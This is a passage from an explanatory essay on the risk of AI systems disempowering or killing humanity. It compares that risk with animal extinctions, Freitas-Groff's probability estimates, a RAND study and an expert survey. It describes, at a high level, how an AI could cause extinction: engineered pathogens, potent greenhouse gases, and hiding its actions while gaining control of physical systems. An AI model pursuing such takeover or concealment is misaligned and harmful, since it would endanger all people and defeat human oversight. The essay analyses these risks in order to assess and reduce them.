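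These animals are not empowered, because they cannot change the terms on which they live. Their numbers can also collapse when people change their minds. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all their mink, more than 15 million animals, after a mutated coronavirus spread from mink to people. Humans who lived comfortably on the leftovers of a machine economy, or as its pets, would still count as permanently disempowered.

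### Turning the record into a probability

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to derive probabilities from such precedents. The method is to choose a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question, and count how often they ended in disaster. Forecasters often begin this way and then adjust for whatever makes the new case different.

The answer depends enormously on the class:

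| Reference class | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Plants and animals assessed for the Red List, last 500 years | about 0.6% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% |
| Large-mammal genera in Africa | 18% |
| Large-mammal species worldwide after humans spread | 50% |
| Large-mammal genera in Australia | 88% |
| Other kinds of human alive 100,000 years ago | 100% |

The 0.6 per cent comes from dividing the 912 extinctions that Saban and Wiens analysed by the roughly 163,000 species whose current status they examined. The 16 and 50 per cent figures are Freitas-Groff's. The rows cover very different lengths of time, and humans did not cause every loss in them.

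Freitas-Groff also asks how dangerous a clever species usually is. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and the other seven have apparently never driven another species extinct. Dividing the 50 per cent by eight gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1 per cent. The figure for invasive mammals is also low. Each predatory mammal that people bring to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals make no measurable difference.

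Freitas-Groff averages these figures in two ways. The ordinary average of 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 25 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to small numbers, is equivalent to about 3 per cent for the same pair. For newly intelligent or invasive species, the chance of extinction within fifty years is 6.7 per cent by the ordinary average and 0.5 per cent by the geometric mean.

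After adding other classes, such as dangerous inventions and asteroids, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. The estimates cover every way AI might cause extinction, including deliberately, so the chance from competition alone would be lower. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and intends the estimates as a starting point.

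The undivided figures fit the threat model better than the figures divided by eight. In the threat model, AI systems can do most of what people do and hold much of the world's power, and gorillas have never been in that position. Dividing by eight is reasonable for someone who doesn't know whether AI will be more like humans or more like gorillas.

Even the undivided figures are not really probabilities, because the large mammals all met the same species. Their losses are closer to a single observation of what one dominant species did than to hundreds of independent experiments. Reading 50 per cent as the risk to humans would also mean treating humans as a typical large mammal, but humans are far more numerous and widespread than any of the large mammals that died out.

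Freitas-Groff's estimates are much higher for AI control of resources than for extinction. On average, they have AI controlling 16 to 26 per cent of the resources that humans now control. People would not necessarily be disempowered, since they could still tell the AI what to do with those resources. But the gap between control and extinction matches the animal record, in which humans have taken over about half of the habitable land while most species are still alive.

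### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences favour humans. People choose how to train AI systems and which ones to release, whereas mammoths had no influence over what their hunters were like. People also have a warning that the moas of New Zealand lacked, since researchers have been writing about AI and extinction for decades. And people can bargain, sue, pay, threaten and form alliances, with help from AI systems.

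The value of these advantages depends on when people use them. A developer can retrain a model before releasing it, but not once it runs its own factories. Understanding a danger is also less useful if nobody has an incentive to act on it, as the vaquita's case shows.

Other differences make AI more dangerous than humans were. Humans need the same air, water and temperatures as other mammals, so they have had a selfish reason to stop long before causing a change that would kill all mammals. Machines would keep working in conditions that no mammal could survive. People also left other species alone in places that were too cold, steep or dry to farm, but solar panels work well in deserts and data centres work well in the cold.

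AI could also change faster than any species. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, and most animals they endangered had many generations in which to move or adapt. Freitas-Groff tries to allow for this by measuring time in computation instead of years. On that measure, there is about a 25 per cent chance that AI would do as much computing in its first ten years as all humans did up to the end of the large-mammal extinctions, and it would almost certainly do so within fifty. But AI would not clear land faster just because it thinks faster, so Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to the possibility that it would need as much real time as a biological species. The growth rate of factories and power plants would be a better measure for this threat model, and it falls between those two.

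### How hard it is to kill everyone

Extinction also requires killing the last survivors, wherever they are. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could do this if it tried. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

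Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because there are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland. Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone if the AI also found a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

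Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people. Scientific American also reports that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

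That conclusion applies to the scenarios the team studied, which were all deliberate. Expanding AI-run industry would not need intent or secrecy to cause such harm, but it would still need control of physical systems and independence from people. Both are already part of the threat model. The team did not examine an economy whose energy use kept doubling, so its finding about ordinary climate change is weak evidence about waste heat.

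The strong greenhouse gases show how large such an economy would have to be. Electrical equipment leaks sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest, and world emissions are about 9,000 tonnes a year. Releasing 300 million tonnes at that rate would take about 33,000 years. An industry a thousand times larger, with proportionally larger leaks, would do it in about 33 years, but if its energy use had also grown a thousandfold, its waste heat would be deadly by itself. This route could therefore lead to accidental extinction only after extraordinary growth that nobody stopped.

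Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would not have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control. The same applies to side effects. A scattered population can survive one disaster and recover, as people did after the Black Death. But if the expansion continues and eventually reaches the population's refuges, the population can't recover, and being scattered will only have delayed the harm.

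### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. It reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey recruited 272 experts and ran for three rounds in late 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

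The following risks are the most relevant to this threat model. The middle column assumes that governments and companies carry on as they are, and the last column assumes that they take practical, cost-effective precautions:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

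The 17 per cent figure for environmental harm comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, PPC Land's report on the study. Environmental harm and competition started at about the same level, but experts expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition about twice as much. One expert explained that large models and data centres would keep using energy and straining resources. But only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, so a few people could have shifted that result.

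The ratings cover the threat model only indirectly. The closest category is "multi-agent risks", which includes conflict between AI systems and selection pressures. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between AI developers or states, not between AI systems. Experts gave every category at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. One expert compared the spread of millions of AI agents to "releasing a virus or invasive species". Another thought that interactions between agents mostly made other risks worse and were not much of a risk by themselves.

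This study's definition of catastrophe also includes events far milder than extinction. An event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths or by causing more than $100 billion in losses, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about extinction itself, the typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the typical forecaster with a strong record put it at about 0.4 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the progress that lets AI systems work for hours or days without human help.
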